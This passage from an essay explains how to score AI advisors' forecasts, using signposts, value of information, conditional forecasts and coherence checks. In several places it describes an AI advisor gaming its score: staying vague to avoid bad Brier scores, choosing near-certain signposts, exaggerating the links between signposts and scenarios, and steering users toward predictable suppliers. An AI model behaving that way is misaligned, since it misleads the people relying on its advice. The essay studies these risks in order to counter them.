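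The faulty program had been registered in advance, and it ran without any sign of trouble. A program that searches AI advice for percentages could make the same kind of mistake by missing "one chance in five" or counting "a 20% tariff" as a forecast, so somebody has to read a sample of the answers.

Even with perfect scoring, the game differs greatly from open-ended advice. The sender knows the exact number, so a vague message must be a choice, whereas an AI advisor doesn't know what the trade ministry will do and may be vague because it is being honest. The game also states the payoff and allows only a short message, while a chatbot has no stated payoff and can write at length. The benchmark's receiver learned from hundreds of messages, but a chatbot's user sees only a few answers.

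### The missing experiment

None of these tests let a model choose between giving a probability and giving a set of scenarios while varying only whether it expected to be scored. The tournaments and Lu's prompts required numbers, and the cheap-talk game didn't involve forecasting.

Researchers could test this with a fairly simple experiment. They could take several hundred open tournament questions and rewrite each one the way a manager might put it, for example "We buy most of this mineral from one country. What should we expect from its trade ministry over the next year?" The same model would answer two versions of each question in separate conversations. One version would add that somebody will score the answer against what happens, and neither would ask for a probability. The researchers would then count how often the answers to each version gave a probability for a clearly defined outcome.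 They wouldn't have to wait for the outcomes, and leakage would hardly matter.

Researchers should also run a third version that requires a percentage. If those percentages later prove no more accurate than equal weights, the model had little information to add, and its scenarios were a reasonable answer. If they prove more accurate, the scenarios left out something useful.

A difference in the results is hard to interpret. A model may take the mention of scoring as a hint that the user wants numbers and give more of them, while an advisor that was protecting its record would have a reason to give fewer. The two effects could cancel out and look like no effect.

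One way to separate them is to announce the scoring in both versions but change how the scorer treats answers without a probability. Suppose that on yes/no questions the model is 95% sure of half its answers and 60% sure of the rest. If its beliefs are well calibrated, its expected Brier score is about 0.05 on the easy half and 0.24 on the hard half, or 0.14 overall. If the scorer leaves out answers without probabilities, the model can cut its average to 0.05 by being vague about every hard question. If the scorer counts them as 50%, each vague answer scores 0.25, slightly worse than the 0.24 expected from giving a probability.

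The hint that the user wants numbers is the same under both scoring rules. If the model gave fewer probabilities on hard questions only under the rule that leaves out vague answers, that would be evidence that it becomes vague to avoid a bad score. About 350 questions under each rule would usually be enough to detect a drop from 40% to 30% in the share of answers that include a probability.

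## Turning scenarios and signposts into questions that resolve

A manager can receive scenarios and still score the advisor. Certain events become more likely in the months before a ban, for example, and people can forecast those events and check whether they happen. Several groups have developed ways to do this since 2020. The early methods relied on people to write the questions, while newer ones leave much of the writing to AI.

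### Clusters of short-term questions

The idea comes from *A Better Crystal Ball* (Scoblic and Tetlock, 2020), the *Foreign Affairs* essay behind the exchange in *Foresight*. Scoblic and Tetlock argue that scenarios are too broad to guide a decision and that a forecast of one event is too narrow.

Scoblic and Tetlock use the example of four scenarios that RAND wrote for China in 2050, called "triumphant", "ascendant", "stagnant" and "imploding". Nobody can grade these for decades, so they propose giving each scenario a cluster of short-term questions whose answers would make it look more or less likely. For "triumphant China", they suggest asking whether China would control Itu Aba, an island held by Taiwan, at the end of 2020, whether its economy would grow by more than 10% in 2023, and when its international television network would overtake Voice of America in weekly African viewers.

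Every question has to pass the "clairvoyance test", which means that somebody who could see the future could answer it without asking what it meant. "Will the ministry get tougher on exporters?" fails. "Will the ministry publish a draft regulation on exports of this mineral by March 31?" passes once "draft regulation" is defined.

US intelligence agencies have kept lists of warning signs since the early 1960s. Scoblic and Tetlock think clusters of questions would improve on them. Precise wording would prevent arguments about what counted, and including questions that could count against a scenario would make it harder to notice only the evidence for it. A varied cluster would also keep one event from counting too much. They think the most important advantage is that forecasts give a warning before anything has happened. If good forecasters raise the chance that China will take Taiwan from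 10% to 20%, the US Navy can act on that even if China never tries.

Somebody still has to pick the right questions. Scoblic and Tetlock cite a study of nearly two million State Department cables from the 1970s, which found that diplomats were often bad at judging which current events would matter historically. Scoblic and Tetlock's own questions also vary in quality. One was whether China's economy would grow by more than 10%. That question passes the clairvoyance test but is nearly useless. Growth was about 5% in 2023 and hadn't exceeded 10% since 2010, so almost everybody would have expected a "no", and that answer fits all four scenarios.

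### One signpost, worked through

The mineral example shows how to measure a signpost's usefulness. The advisor adds a signpost to its original forecast. The signpost is that the ministry will publish a draft regulation by the end of March, and the advisor says how likely this is under each scenario.

| | Ban | Licensing | No change | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the scenario | 20% | 50% | 30% | 100% |
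| Chance of a draft under that scenario | 80% | 40% | 10% | |
| Chance of the scenario with a draft | 16% | 20% | 3% | 39% |
| Chance of the scenario without a draft | 4% | 30% | 27% | 61% |
| Chance of the scenario once a draft appears | 41% | 51% | 8% | 100% |
| Chance of the scenario if none appears | 7% | 49% | 44% | 100% |

The last two rows come from dividing the third row by 39% and the fourth by 61%, which is Bayes' rule.

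The advisor has now made a forecast that the manager can score at the end of March, long before the twelve months are up. If a draft appears, the 39% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.37, and if not, 0.15. One score is weak evidence, but a manufacturer that buys 30 materials could ask for four signposts on each and have 120 scored forecasts by spring. The manager can also check whether the advisor keeps to its own figures. If a draft appears and the advisor still puts a ban at 20%, it needs to cite other news that makes a ban less likely.

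The value of information is how much learning the answer is expected to change the forecast. One way to calculate it is to square the change in the ban forecast in each case and take the average:

$$0.39\,(0.41-0.20)^2 + 0.61\,(0.07-0.20)^2 \approx 0.028$$

The largest possible value is 0.16, for a signpost that revealed for certain whether the ban would happen. It would move the forecast from 20% to 100% one time in five and to zero otherwise, so the average squared change is 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2². The draft regulation's value is therefore about 18% of the maximum. Knowing whether there was a draft also lowers the advisor's expected Brier score on the ban by the same 0.028, from 0.16 to about 0.13.

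A signpost can also be worth money. At a 20% chance of a ban, the manager doesn't buy the stockpile. After a draft, the chance is 41%, which is above the 25% threshold, so buying brings an expected net gain of about $1.3 million. A draft appears 39% of the time, so waiting for the signpost is worth about $500,000. (This assumes that no ban arrives before March and that other buyers don't push up the price as soon as they read the draft, though they probably would.) A signpost that only moved the ban forecast between 15% and 24% would have some value of information but wouldn't save this manager any money.

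More signposts help only if they carry separate information. Suppose customs officers start asking who the final buyer is, and the advisor gives this signpost the same probabilities in the three scenarios: 80%, 40% and 10%. If the two signposts are independent within each scenario, seeing both raises the chance of a ban to 61%. But if the officers are asking because of the draft, the second signpost adds no information and the chance is still 41%.

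### Three scenarios for 2025

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) tried a version of Scoblic and Tetlock's idea almost immediately. *Future Indices* (Page, Aiken and Murdick, 2020) set out three scenarios for 2025 based on whether US-China tensions would rise and whether the American AI industry would boom.

In "Tense Economic-Security Balance", the industry boomed and tensions rose. In "Virtually Integrated", the industry boomed while tensions eased, and in "Domestic & Securitized", the industry declined while tensions rose. The scenarios don't include the fourth combination, in which the industry declined and tensions eased, because experts thought it unlikely.

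They then broke each scenario into predictors, such as rising tensions or a growing remote workforce, and found statistics to stand in for each one. For tensions they used trade, visas for Chinese workers with exceptional skills, American opinion of China, and Chinese incursions into Japanese airspace. About 1,000 registered forecasters, mostly graduate students, predicted the values of these statistics on Foretell, CSET's forecasting site.

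To see whether the crowd expected something unusual, Page and colleagues compared its forecast with a projection from past data. The crowd expected US-China trade of $505 billion in 2021, which was $142 billion below the projection. Page and colleagues divided this gap by the width of the projection's 95% confidence interval, $156 billion, to get a "trend departure" of 0.9. The trend departures for the four tension statistics averaged 0.6, so the crowd expected tensions to rise faster than the trend.

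Page and colleagues concluded that the two scenarios with rising tensions were the most likely. Of the two, "Tense Economic-Security Balance" now looks closer to what happened. The AI industry boomed, and in spring 2025 the United States briefly put tariffs of more than 100% on Chinese goods. The scenario's deep divisions between the Defense Department and the AI industry fit less well, since several leading AI companies signed defense contracts that year and the government's clash with Anthropic came only in 2026.

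The trade forecasts behind this fairly good reading were poor, however:

| US-China goods trade | Crowd's forecast | Projection of past data | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $491 billion | $622 billion | About $559 billion |
| 2021 | $505 billion | $647 billion | About $657 billion |

The projection and the crowd were off by similar amounts in 2020, but in 2021 the projection was off by about $10 billion and the crowd by about $150 billion. Trade did fall sharply in 2025, after the tariffs, so in this case people got the scenario more or less right even though they got a signpost wrong.

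The choice of scenarios also depended on how Page and colleagues weighed the predictors. The largest departure by far, 5.2, was in remote jobs for software engineers, and it favored "Virtually Integrated". Adding up the departures for and against each scenario with equal weights would have put that scenario first with 4.3, against 1.0 for "Tense Economic-Security Balance" and −4.3 for "Domestic & Securitized". They didn't add them up, because with so few statistics the total would have magnified any errors. That was sensible, and equal weights would have favored the wrong scenario. But they then had to rely on judgment for the last step, and they described the result as a "close battle" between two scenarios without giving probabilities, so nobody can score it.

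Foretell later moved to the University of Maryland and then to RAND, which has now closed it. RAND's archive contains 409 questions, 298 of them scored. It records how each question resolved and how the crowd's forecast changed, which is far more than most scenario exercises preserve.

### Ranking questions by what they would change

Page and colleagues chose their statistics by judgment, while the Forecasting Research Institute tried to measure which questions were worth asking. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) started with a question that nobody will be able to settle for decades, whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, and looked for earlier events that would change people's answers.

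The researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI or catastrophic risk and three superforecasters, for about an hour each. Interviewees first gave their probability of extinction. They then named an event that they thought had at least a 10% chance of happening by a given year, such as 2030, and that would greatly raise this probability. They gave a new probability of extinction assuming the event happened, and repeated the exercise for later years. The result is a conditional tree, a chain of events with a probability of the final outcome attached to each. Interviewees tended to propose dramatic, unlikely events, although the researchers thought their interview technique might have encouraged this.

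Other team members turned the ideas into 75 questions with resolution criteria. For example, they defined an AI "disempowerment" event by a list of measurable harms, including AI systems preventing at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and what they would believe about extinction if it did or didn't happen.

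McCaslin and colleagues' formula for value of information has the same structure as the mineral calculation, but it uses logarithms instead of squares. If *U* is the final outcome and *c* the earlier event, then

$$\text{VOI} = P(c)\,D\big(P(U|c),\,P(U)\big) + P(\text{not } c)\,D\big(P(U|\text{not } c),\,P(U)\big)$$

where *D* measures the distance from the old probability *p* to the new one *p′*:

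$$D(p',p) = p'\log\frac{p'}{p} + (1-p')\log\frac{1-p'}{1-p}$$

With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit. The draft regulation scores 0.128 bits out of a possible 0.722, again about 18%, though the two formulas don't always give such similar percentages. McCaslin and colleagues also report percentages of the maximum, because someone who starts out nearly certain can't expect any question to change their mind much.

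They compared 13 of their questions with ten popular AI questions from forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten. Among questions resolving by 2030, theirs were on average nine times as informative, which was statistically significant. Among those resolving later, theirs were eleven times as informative, but that difference could have been due to chance. Their best question, about AI causing large-scale deaths to which people respond ineffectively, scored 6.3% of the maximum, compared with 0.28% for the best platform question. The comparison somewhat favors their questions, because platform users mostly pick questions they find interesting, not signposts to 2100.

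The ratings also come from only eight people, who spent no more than a minute on each question and were relatively skeptical of the risk. More importantly, they reported how much they expected to change their minds, so someone with a mistaken theory of how AI could cause extinction would rate that theory's signposts highly. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking, when questions begin to resolve in 2030, whether forecasters change their beliefs by as much as they predicted.

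### Integrated strategic forecasting

In 2026, RAND and Metaculus published a method called integrated strategic forecasting, which puts scenario planning and value of information into one procedure. It has five steps:

1. Project managers and the people who will use the results agree on the topic, the period and the purpose.
2. Experts write scenarios, break them down into observable signals, and turn the signals into questions that can resolve. They use value of information to decide which questions to keep.
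3. The team arranges the questions on a "forecasting map" that shows which part of the problem each one belongs to.
4. As forecasts change, the team feeds the probabilities and the forecasters' reasons back into the scenarios. If a question resolves in a surprising way, they reconsider their assumptions.
5. They brief policymakers, at a time that suits the planning cycle, and start again.

The second step uses the hierarchy explained in RAND's *Issue Decomposition*, which runs from a strategic issue to the "drivers" that influence it, narrower "sub-drivers", signals and finally forecast questions. For the mineral buyer, one driver might be the country's plans to process its ore at home, and a sub-driver might be the building of processing plants. The number of building permits would be a signal, and the question could be whether the country will issue at least three by June 30.

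The fourth step matters most for accountability because it makes someone responsible for revisiting the signposts. Like Shell's 1972 presentations, the method can't make its audience act, but it at least schedules the next briefing.

AI can now do part of the work. McCaslin and colleagues named labor as the main drawback of their method and suggested that language models might help. Metaculus has since used its own AI tool to draw a forecasting map for the question of how AI will develop now that companies sell agents as desktop products. In RAND's *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026) present forecasting as an addition to scenario planning and similar techniques, which intelligence analysts would keep using.

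### Questions written and resolved by AI

A company checking thousands of answers from AI advisors couldn't hold an interview about each one. FutureSearch has built a system that writes forecasting questions and later resolves them. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of the system on events in the last months of 2025.

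The system starts from a "seed", which can be any text. Bosse and colleagues used 2,000 news articles and 500 explanations of company revenue forecasts. AI agents with web access proposed several rough questions for each seed, and other agents added resolution criteria, which produced 14,073 questions. A third group of agents graded them for quality, ambiguity and whether an AI could find out the answer. The system kept only questions with the top grade on all three. After it removed duplicates, 1,499 were left, about 11% of the total.

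In January 2026, three agents running on Gemini 3 Pro looked up what had happened. They disagreed on 131 questions, and for those an agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 gave its own answer. A human expert then resolved 100 of the questions by hand. Three of the 100 could not be resolved under their own rules, and the agents had made four mistakes. Bosse and colleagues estimate from this check that about 96% of the questions are verifiable and unambiguous and that the system resolves about 95% correctly. With only 100 questions checked, the true error rate for resolution could be anywhere from about 2% to 10%.

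By the same measure, about 8% of Metaculus questions have turned out unusable, so the AI system did at least as well as people. Outside forecasters who read 149 of its questions were stricter, accepting about three quarters, calling 17% trivial or uninteresting, and rejecting 8% as ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

The agents had the most trouble confirming that something obscure had not happened. One question was whether the US Treasury would add at least five names connected to Venezuela to its sanctions list by the end of the year. An agent has to search a database to answer it, and the Gemini agents got it wrong. The mineral signpost could cause the same trouble if the ministry published its draft only as a long PDF on a website with a search form.

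Even so, the time savings are large. Resolving a question by hand took 13 minutes on average, so one person would have needed about 325 hours to resolve the full set.

An AI advisor's scenario answer could also serve as a seed text. The system would turn "watch for consultations on licensing" into several dated questions, and the manager would ask the advisor for a probability on each. This might work less well than starting from a news article, because three general paragraphs contain fewer names and dates. If almost none of the questions passed the filters, that would suggest the answer was too vague to test.

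### Questions that resolve but don't inform

A system like this checks whether a question has an answer. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the answer matters. It gave eight language models 293 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. For each, the model had to write a smaller question that would resolve within a given 30-day window and whose answer would change people's minds about the larger one. Dai and colleagues then looked up when the smaller question resolved and measured how far the larger question's market price moved between the day before and the day after. Questions that could not be resolved scored zero, so the models gained nothing by being vague.

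The models wrote answerable questions 86% to 95% of the time, but they were much worse at picking informative ones. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, averaging 0.016 bits. Choosing a moment at random would have scored 0.007 bits, because prices are always moving a little, and choosing the moment of the largest move in hindsight would have scored 0.129. Only the three strongest models did significantly better than random timing.

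Stronger models clearly did better, and the newest ones tested date from early 2026, so current models may well have improved. The draft regulation in the mineral example would score 0.128 bits, about as much as the hindsight choice. This suggests that the example's invented numbers are generous, since real signposts are rarely so surprising.

Small differences in wording had large effects on scores. After thieves stole jewels from the Louvre, traders in one market bet on whether any would be returned by December 31. Claude Opus 4.6 generated a question about whether French police would identify or arrest a suspect, and DeepSeek-V3.1 generated one about whether they would both arrest and charge a suspect. Police arrested two men on October 25 and the market moved, so the first question scored 0.135 bits. By the time prosecutors brought charges four days later, traders had mostly allowed for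 them, and the second question scored 0.002 bits. A manager who watches for a regulation's final text instead of its first draft could be just as late.

### Different links behind the same 39%

The score in March covers only the 39%. The figures that connect the draft to each scenario don't enter into it, and very different ones give the same total:

| Chance of a draft under ban / licensing / no change | Overall | Ban forecast after a draft | Ban forecast without one | Stated value of information |
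|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 / 40 / 10 | 39% | 41% | 7% | 18% of maximum |
| 39 / 39 / 39 | 39% | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| 10 / 40 / 57 | 39% | 5% | 30% | 9% |
| 100 / 38 / 0 | 39% | 51% | 0% | 39% |

An advisor with the third set of figures believes that a draft makes a ban less likely, perhaps because the ministry publishes drafts only for rules it is willing to negotiate. This advisor would get the same score in March as the one in the first row, yet the two would give the manager opposite advice about the stockpile. The last row shows that an advisor could more than double the stated value of its signpost without any risk to its March score.

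One of Scoblic and Tetlock's questions about China has this problem. In March 2025, the US government put nearly all of Voice of America's staff on leave. If China's network overtook Voice of America among African viewers as a result, a forecaster who had predicted this would score well, but it would be poor evidence that China was triumphant.

Testing the links requires following many cases to the end and counting how often a ban came after a draft. If no draft appears, the 41% can't be tested, and scoring such forecasts needs special methods. AI systems may also be worse at conditional forecasts than at ordinary ones. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year earlier that models did significantly worse on conditional questions, and that experts there still thought the models were worse than top superforecasters.

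Some indirect evidence suggests that AI-written signposts are informative. When Dai and colleagues told other models how Claude Opus 4.6's questions had resolved, those models' average Brier score on the larger questions improved from 0.198 to 0.176. Bosse and colleagues had an agent write three to five smaller questions for each of 500 larger ones and forecast those first, and the score on the larger ones improved from 0.141 to 0.132. That gain might have come from the extra research, some of it done two days later, rather than from the smaller questions themselves.

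A signpost can also be informative about the world but have little to do with the advisor's own forecast. Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, asked models to name in advance the factual questions their forecasts would depend on. They then generated many forecasts of the same event and looked for the facts these forecasts disagreed on. The two lists overlapped less than they would have if shuffled at random. Before forecasting a basketball game, for instance, a model named free throws as a possible deciding factor, but its forecasts differed over how many turnovers one team had forced in an earlier game.

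This is a good reason not to treat an advisor's list of signposts as an explanation of its percentages, but it's weaker evidence against the signposts themselves. Many of the disagreements were about things that had already happened, and a future event wouldn't count as a crux in this study if all the forecasts agreed on its effect, for example that a draft regulation would make a ban more likely.

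### What is easy to measure

People who write questions with strict criteria tend to ask about things that leave a record. Page and colleagues call the gap between what they want to measure and what they can measure "the problem of measurement". For example, they use trade figures to gauge political tensions, but companies can keep trading while two governments quarrel, and trade can fall because of a pandemic.

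McCaslin and colleagues had the same difficulty. Using the researcher Joe Carlsmith's definition, one interviewee proposed the development of an advanced AI system that can plan and is aware of its strategic situation as a signpost. The finished question is whether Carlsmith will say by 2030 that he is at least 90% confident that such a system exists. This is much easier to resolve, but the answer now depends partly on how cautious Carlsmith is.

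Automatic filters could make the drift worse. Bosse and colleagues' system discards any question whose answer its agents don't expect to be able to look up. If the best sign of a coming ban is a change of mood among five officials, the system will discard any question about it, and the manager will be left with questions about trade figures and official notices. A manager can partly guard against this by keeping the original signpost next to the question and asking somebody who knows the country whether one could happen without the other.

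### Safe signposts

An advisor that knows it will be scored on signposts could choose ones whose outcomes are almost certain. If it predicts with 99% confidence that the ministry will issue at least one press release by March, it will almost certainly get a Brier score of 0.0001. Ten such signposts would give it a near-perfect record, but their value of information is zero because the ministry issues press releases under every scenario.

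Predicting that nothing will happen can be nearly as safe. Bosse and colleagues noticed that questions about whether a large institution would carry out an announced plan within three months almost always resolved "no". An advisor that had learned this could fill its list with announced plans, give each a 3% chance, and look well informed about the ministry.

Questions can also be too easy. Paleka and colleagues point out that when an AI writes questions from news articles about past events, the answer is often "yes", and the questions contain specific details that give it away. Bosse and colleagues avoided most of these problems by writing their questions before the events, and only 29% resolved "yes". An advisor that gave every question a 29% chance would have had a Brier score of about 0.21, while the best model scored 0.134 (lower is better).

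Comparing the advisor with a simple rule of that kind removes most of the reward for safe signposts, since anybody could get the same score on the press releases. Requiring a high value of information also helps, unless the advisor supplies the figures, because it can exaggerate the links. Dai and colleagues used market prices, which the models couldn't influence. Most purchasing managers won't find a market on their mineral, so they would need a second advisor or a few human forecasters to estimate the links independently.

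The simplest protection is to have someone other than the advisor choose the signposts before asking it for any probabilities. But the manager would then lose any good signposts that only the advisor would have thought of. A reasonable compromise is to let the advisor suggest twenty and have someone else pick the five it must forecast.

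## Scoring conditional forecasts made by AI systems

Scenarios contain many if-then claims. One might include the claim that if a country bans exports of a mineral, the price will double within six months. A careful advisor would give this claim a probability, say 70%. But if the ban has only a 20% chance of happening, there is an 80% chance that the forecast can't be scored.

### When the condition doesn't happen

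The usual rule is to score a conditional forecast only if its condition comes true, and to cancel it otherwise. If the country bans exports and the price doubles, the 70% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.09. If there is a ban but the price doesn't double, it gets 0.49. Without a ban, it gets no score.

This rule is proper as long as the forecast doesn't influence events. Suppose the condition has a chance *c*, and the forecaster believes the conditional probability is *q* but reports *r*. The expected score is

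$$c\,\big[(r-q)^2 + q(1-q)\big]$$

This is the expected score of an ordinary forecast multiplied by *c*, so honesty is still the best policy unless the condition is impossible.

However, this rule barely penalizes dishonest forecasts about unlikely scenarios, where *c* is small. An advisor that believes 70% but reports 95% to sound decisive expects to lose 0.0125 if the ban has a 20% chance, but only about 0.0006 if it has a 1% chance.

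The manager could instead ask for the chance that the country bans exports *and* the price doubles, a question that always resolves. That chance is 0.20 × 0.70, or 14%. But when there is no ban, the score doesn't test the link between the ban and the price. The same exaggeration raises the answer only from 14% to 19%, and its expected penalty falls from 0.0125 to 0.0025. Canceling the forecast when there is no ban tests the link better, even though it produces fewer scores.

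The only real solution to canceled forecasts is to collect many conditional forecasts. A manufacturer with one forecast for each of 30 materials would get about six scores a year. It would need about 500 forecasts to get 100 scores.

Both halves of the claim also need resolution criteria. Suppose the mineral costs $50 a kilo when the advisor answers, and rumors have pushed it to $70 by the day before the ban. "Doubles" could then mean $100 or $140.

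### Advice that changes events

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) studies performative forecasts, which influence what they predict. Its example is a forecast of rising Covid-19 cases that leads a government to prevent the rise. The same thing can happen in an extreme version of the mineral question, where importers lobby whenever the published chance of a ban is above 50%, lobbying always succeeds, and a ban always follows if nobody lobbies. Any forecast above 50% then prevents the ban and any other forecast leads to one, so no forecast is correct.

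A conditional forecast avoids this problem. "The ban will fail if importers lobby and pass if they don't" is correct whatever the importers do after reading it. Sometimes an if-then claim is the only kind of forecast that can be right, so making one isn't always hedging.

For this to work, the condition has to cover every route by which the forecast affects the outcome. One manager who reads that the price will probably double won't move the world market, but if thousands of buyers get the same answer from a popular model, they may stockpile and push the price up. The 70% would then depend on how many people had read the forecast, and the condition would need to mention importers' stocks as well as the ban.

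Even with the right condition, the usual scoring rule can reward a false forecast. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example from earlier research that can also be applied to a manager who needs a backup supplier. The advisor knows that supplier A has a 50% chance of delivering on time and supplier B has a 25% chance. The manager hires whichever supplier the advisor rates higher, and can only score the forecast for that one.

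| Advisor's report for A and B | Manager hires | Expected Brier score | Chance of delivery on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 25% (honest) | A | 0.25 | 50% |
| 20% and 25% | B | 0.19 | 25% |

The false report gets the better score because nobody tests the 20% and B, which is usually late, is easier to predict. An AI advisor wouldn't have to plan this. If a developer trained it on the scores of forecasts that users had acted on, the training could favor answers that steer users toward predictable options.

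Boeken and colleagues prove that if a forecast can influence the condition in any way, no ordinary scoring rule that distinguishes good forecasts from bad ones, including the Brier score, is proper in every case. They discuss three ways around the problem, each of which needs something extra.

One option is to reward the advisor for results. If it earns 1 point for an on-time delivery, it expects 0.5 points from recommending A and 0.25 from recommending B. But it would earn just as much by claiming that A has a 90% chance, so the manager also needs to add a small bonus for accuracy. With a bonus of 0.2 × (1 − Brier score), an honest advisor expects 0.65 points, one that reports 90% for A expects 0.62, and one that steers the manager to B expects 0.41. The bonus has to be smaller than the difference between the suppliers' chances of delivering on time (0.25 here), or the advisor could again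 gain more from accuracy than from recommending the better supplier.

Another approach is to choose partly at random. The manager hires the recommended supplier nine times out of ten and the other one the rest of the time, then divides each score by the probability of the choice made. Both forecasts now count equally on average. The honest advisor's expected total is 0.44 and the dishonest one's is 0.53, which is worse. The drawback is that the manager sometimes knowingly hires the worse supplier. The method also can't be used for conditions the manager doesn't control, such as a foreign government's export ban.

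The third approach is to estimate how unpredictable each supplier is and subtract that from the score, so that B's predictability brings no advantage. This requires at least two observed outcomes under each condition, and it still doesn't penalize the false 20% for A if the manager never hires A.

The usual rule is fine for the claim about the price unless the ministry or the market reacts to the advice. It's riskier for claims such as "if you switch suppliers, deliveries will improve", where the reader decides whether the condition happens.

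### Checks that need no outcome

People can test some conditional forecasts on the day an advisor makes them. An advisor that gives a ban 20% and a doubling after a ban 70%, but gives both together 10% instead of 14%, contradicts itself, and somebody could exploit the contradiction by betting against it:

| Bet against the advisor | No ban | Ban, price doubles | Ban, price doesn't double |
|---|---|---|---|
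| Buy $1 on "ban and doubling" for 10 cents | −10¢ | +90¢ | −10¢ |
| Sell $1 on a doubling for 70 cents, refunded if there is no ban | 0 | −30¢ | +70¢ |
| Sell 70 cents on a ban for 14 cents | +14¢ | −56¢ | −56¢ |
| Total | +4¢ | +4¢ | +4¢ |

A Dutch book is a set of bets that wins whatever happens. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) cites Bruno de Finetti's theorem that a set of probabilities is coherent (it fits some possible probability distribution) exactly when nobody can make a Dutch book against it.

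*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) turned this idea into an automatic test. The program takes forecasting questions, generates logically related ones, asks a model each question separately, and calculates the profit that a bettor could guarantee. It runs ten kinds of check, including the one on conditional probabilities. A model fails a check if the contradiction is at least as bad as giving two opposing candidates 50% and 60% chances of winning. The advisor's 10% would pass by that standard, and would fail only if it were below about 8%.

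OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the better reasoning models, failed the conditional check on 41% of question sets based on forecasting platforms and on 66% of those based on news articles. It also failed more than half the time on a much easier check, which tests whether the chances of an event happening and not happening add up to 100%.

Across the models and prompts that Paleka and colleagues tested, failing the conditional check correlated strongly with a bad Brier score, at 0.92 on the platform questions and 0.71 on the news questions. The correlations were much lower for the check on opposite events, at 0.60 and −0.36. One reason may be that a model can easily pass the opposite-events check without knowing anything. A model that answers 50% to everything passes it but fails the conditional check, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25 and not 0.5.

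I would not lean too hard on the 0.92.

The correlation between accuracy and consistency comes from a small group of models from 2024. Part of it reflects general ability, because better models tend to be both more accurate and more consistent.

Newer work broadly agrees. *Dutch Books for Language Models* also finds that more coherent models tend to be more accurate, that models differ more in coherence than in accuracy, and that coherence gets worse when questions have many logical connections. Questions about a set of scenarios with signposts have many such connections.

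Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, show that the consistency of a model's forecasts depends heavily on how people ask for them. They gave three models 30 sets of related questions about future events. Some sets tested whether the chances of all the alternatives added up to 100%. Others tested whether a narrower event ever got a higher chance than a broader one, or whether two descriptions of the same event got different chances. When each question went into a separate chat, the models' forecasts were inconsistent on more than half the sets in nearly every category. When the questions shared one chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro's forecasts were inconsistent on 10% of the sets and Gemma-4-31B's on one.

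A model that can see its earlier answers can make the next one consistent with them. So the manager should ask each question in a separate chat when testing an advisor, and ask them all in a single chat when getting a set of numbers to plan with. Filbry and colleagues didn't test conditional forecasts directly, but the same advice probably applies to them.

### Coherent and wrong

One advisor might put the probability of a ban at 5%, of a doubling after a ban at 40%, and of both at 2%. Another might answer 20%, 70% and 14%. Both sets of forecasts are coherent, because the first two probabilities multiply to give the third. At least one set must be wrong, but checking the arithmetic can't show which one.

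A contradiction also doesn't show which number is wrong. The advisor that answered 20%, 70% and 10% could fix it by raising the 10% to 14%, lowering the 70% to 50%, or lowering the chance of a ban from 20% to about 14%. The manager would plan differently in each case.

Paleka and colleagues tried to make a model more accurate by repairing its contradictions. Their program asked the model related questions and adjusted the answers to make them fit together better. This made the model more consistent on the checks used for the repairs, but didn't reliably improve its accuracy or its consistency on other checks. Training for accuracy looks more promising. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which rewarding a model for accurate forecasts also reduced its contradictions, although nobody had trained it to be consistent.

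Coherence checks are most useful for claims that nobody can score for years. Paleka and colleagues published 3,000 such checks for questions that resolve by 2028, and a manager could run the same kinds of checks on a scenario set in 2045. If the probabilities fail, the manager has good reason to distrust them, but passing is a much weaker reason for trust.

### Worlds that run a thousand times

The real ministry will decide only once. If researchers could rerun the year 1,000 times and the ministry banned exports in 200 of those runs, they would know that the true chance of a ban was 20%. If the price doubled in 140 of those 200 runs, they would also know that the probability of the price doubling given a ban was 70%, and they could score every forecast.

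Simulated worlds make it possible to score conditional forecasts. IARPA, which had run the Good Judgment Project's tournament, proposed scoring human forecasters this way in 2017, using computer-played games of Civilization. Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) scored 24 language models this way in *ForecastBench-Sim*, using three open-source simulators: a city-building game, a strategy game similar to Civilization, and an epidemic model. They ran each world to a certain point, gave the language models a written report on it, and asked what would happen next. Then they replayed each world 1,000 times from that point with different random numbers.

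The replays also remove luck from the score. Normally, an advisor that correctly gives a ban a 20% chance gets 0.64 if the ban happens. Lee and colleagues use an "excess score", the expected score minus what the true probability would have got. For a yes/no question, it is

$$(f-q)^2$$

where *f* is the forecast and *q* is the share of replays in which the event happened. The correct 20% gets zero. A forecast of 50% gets 0.09.

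Five computer-controlled civilizations had played 60 turns of a strategy game when the models received their report. A typical question was whether two of them would reach a cease-fire or armistice by turn 120. After the model answered, the researchers revealed one fact about turns 61 to 90, such as that a third civilization had gained at least four cities, and asked again. The correct second answer was the share of replays with a cease-fire or armistice, counting only replays in which the fact was true. There were 400 pairs of questions and facts, and each fact was true in at least 100 replays.

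In the 185 pairs where the fact clearly mattered, the models changed their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time, but often by the wrong amount. On average, the revised forecasts were no better than the first. The models did worst where the link between the fact and the question was most direct, such as when they were told that a civilization had lost three cities and asked how many it would have later.

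*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) found a similar weakness in much smaller models trained only to predict text. For the models it lists in detail, the updates went in the right direction 64% to 76% of the time and were generally less than half as large as Bayes' theorem required. In the strategy game, however, the errors were not all in the same direction.

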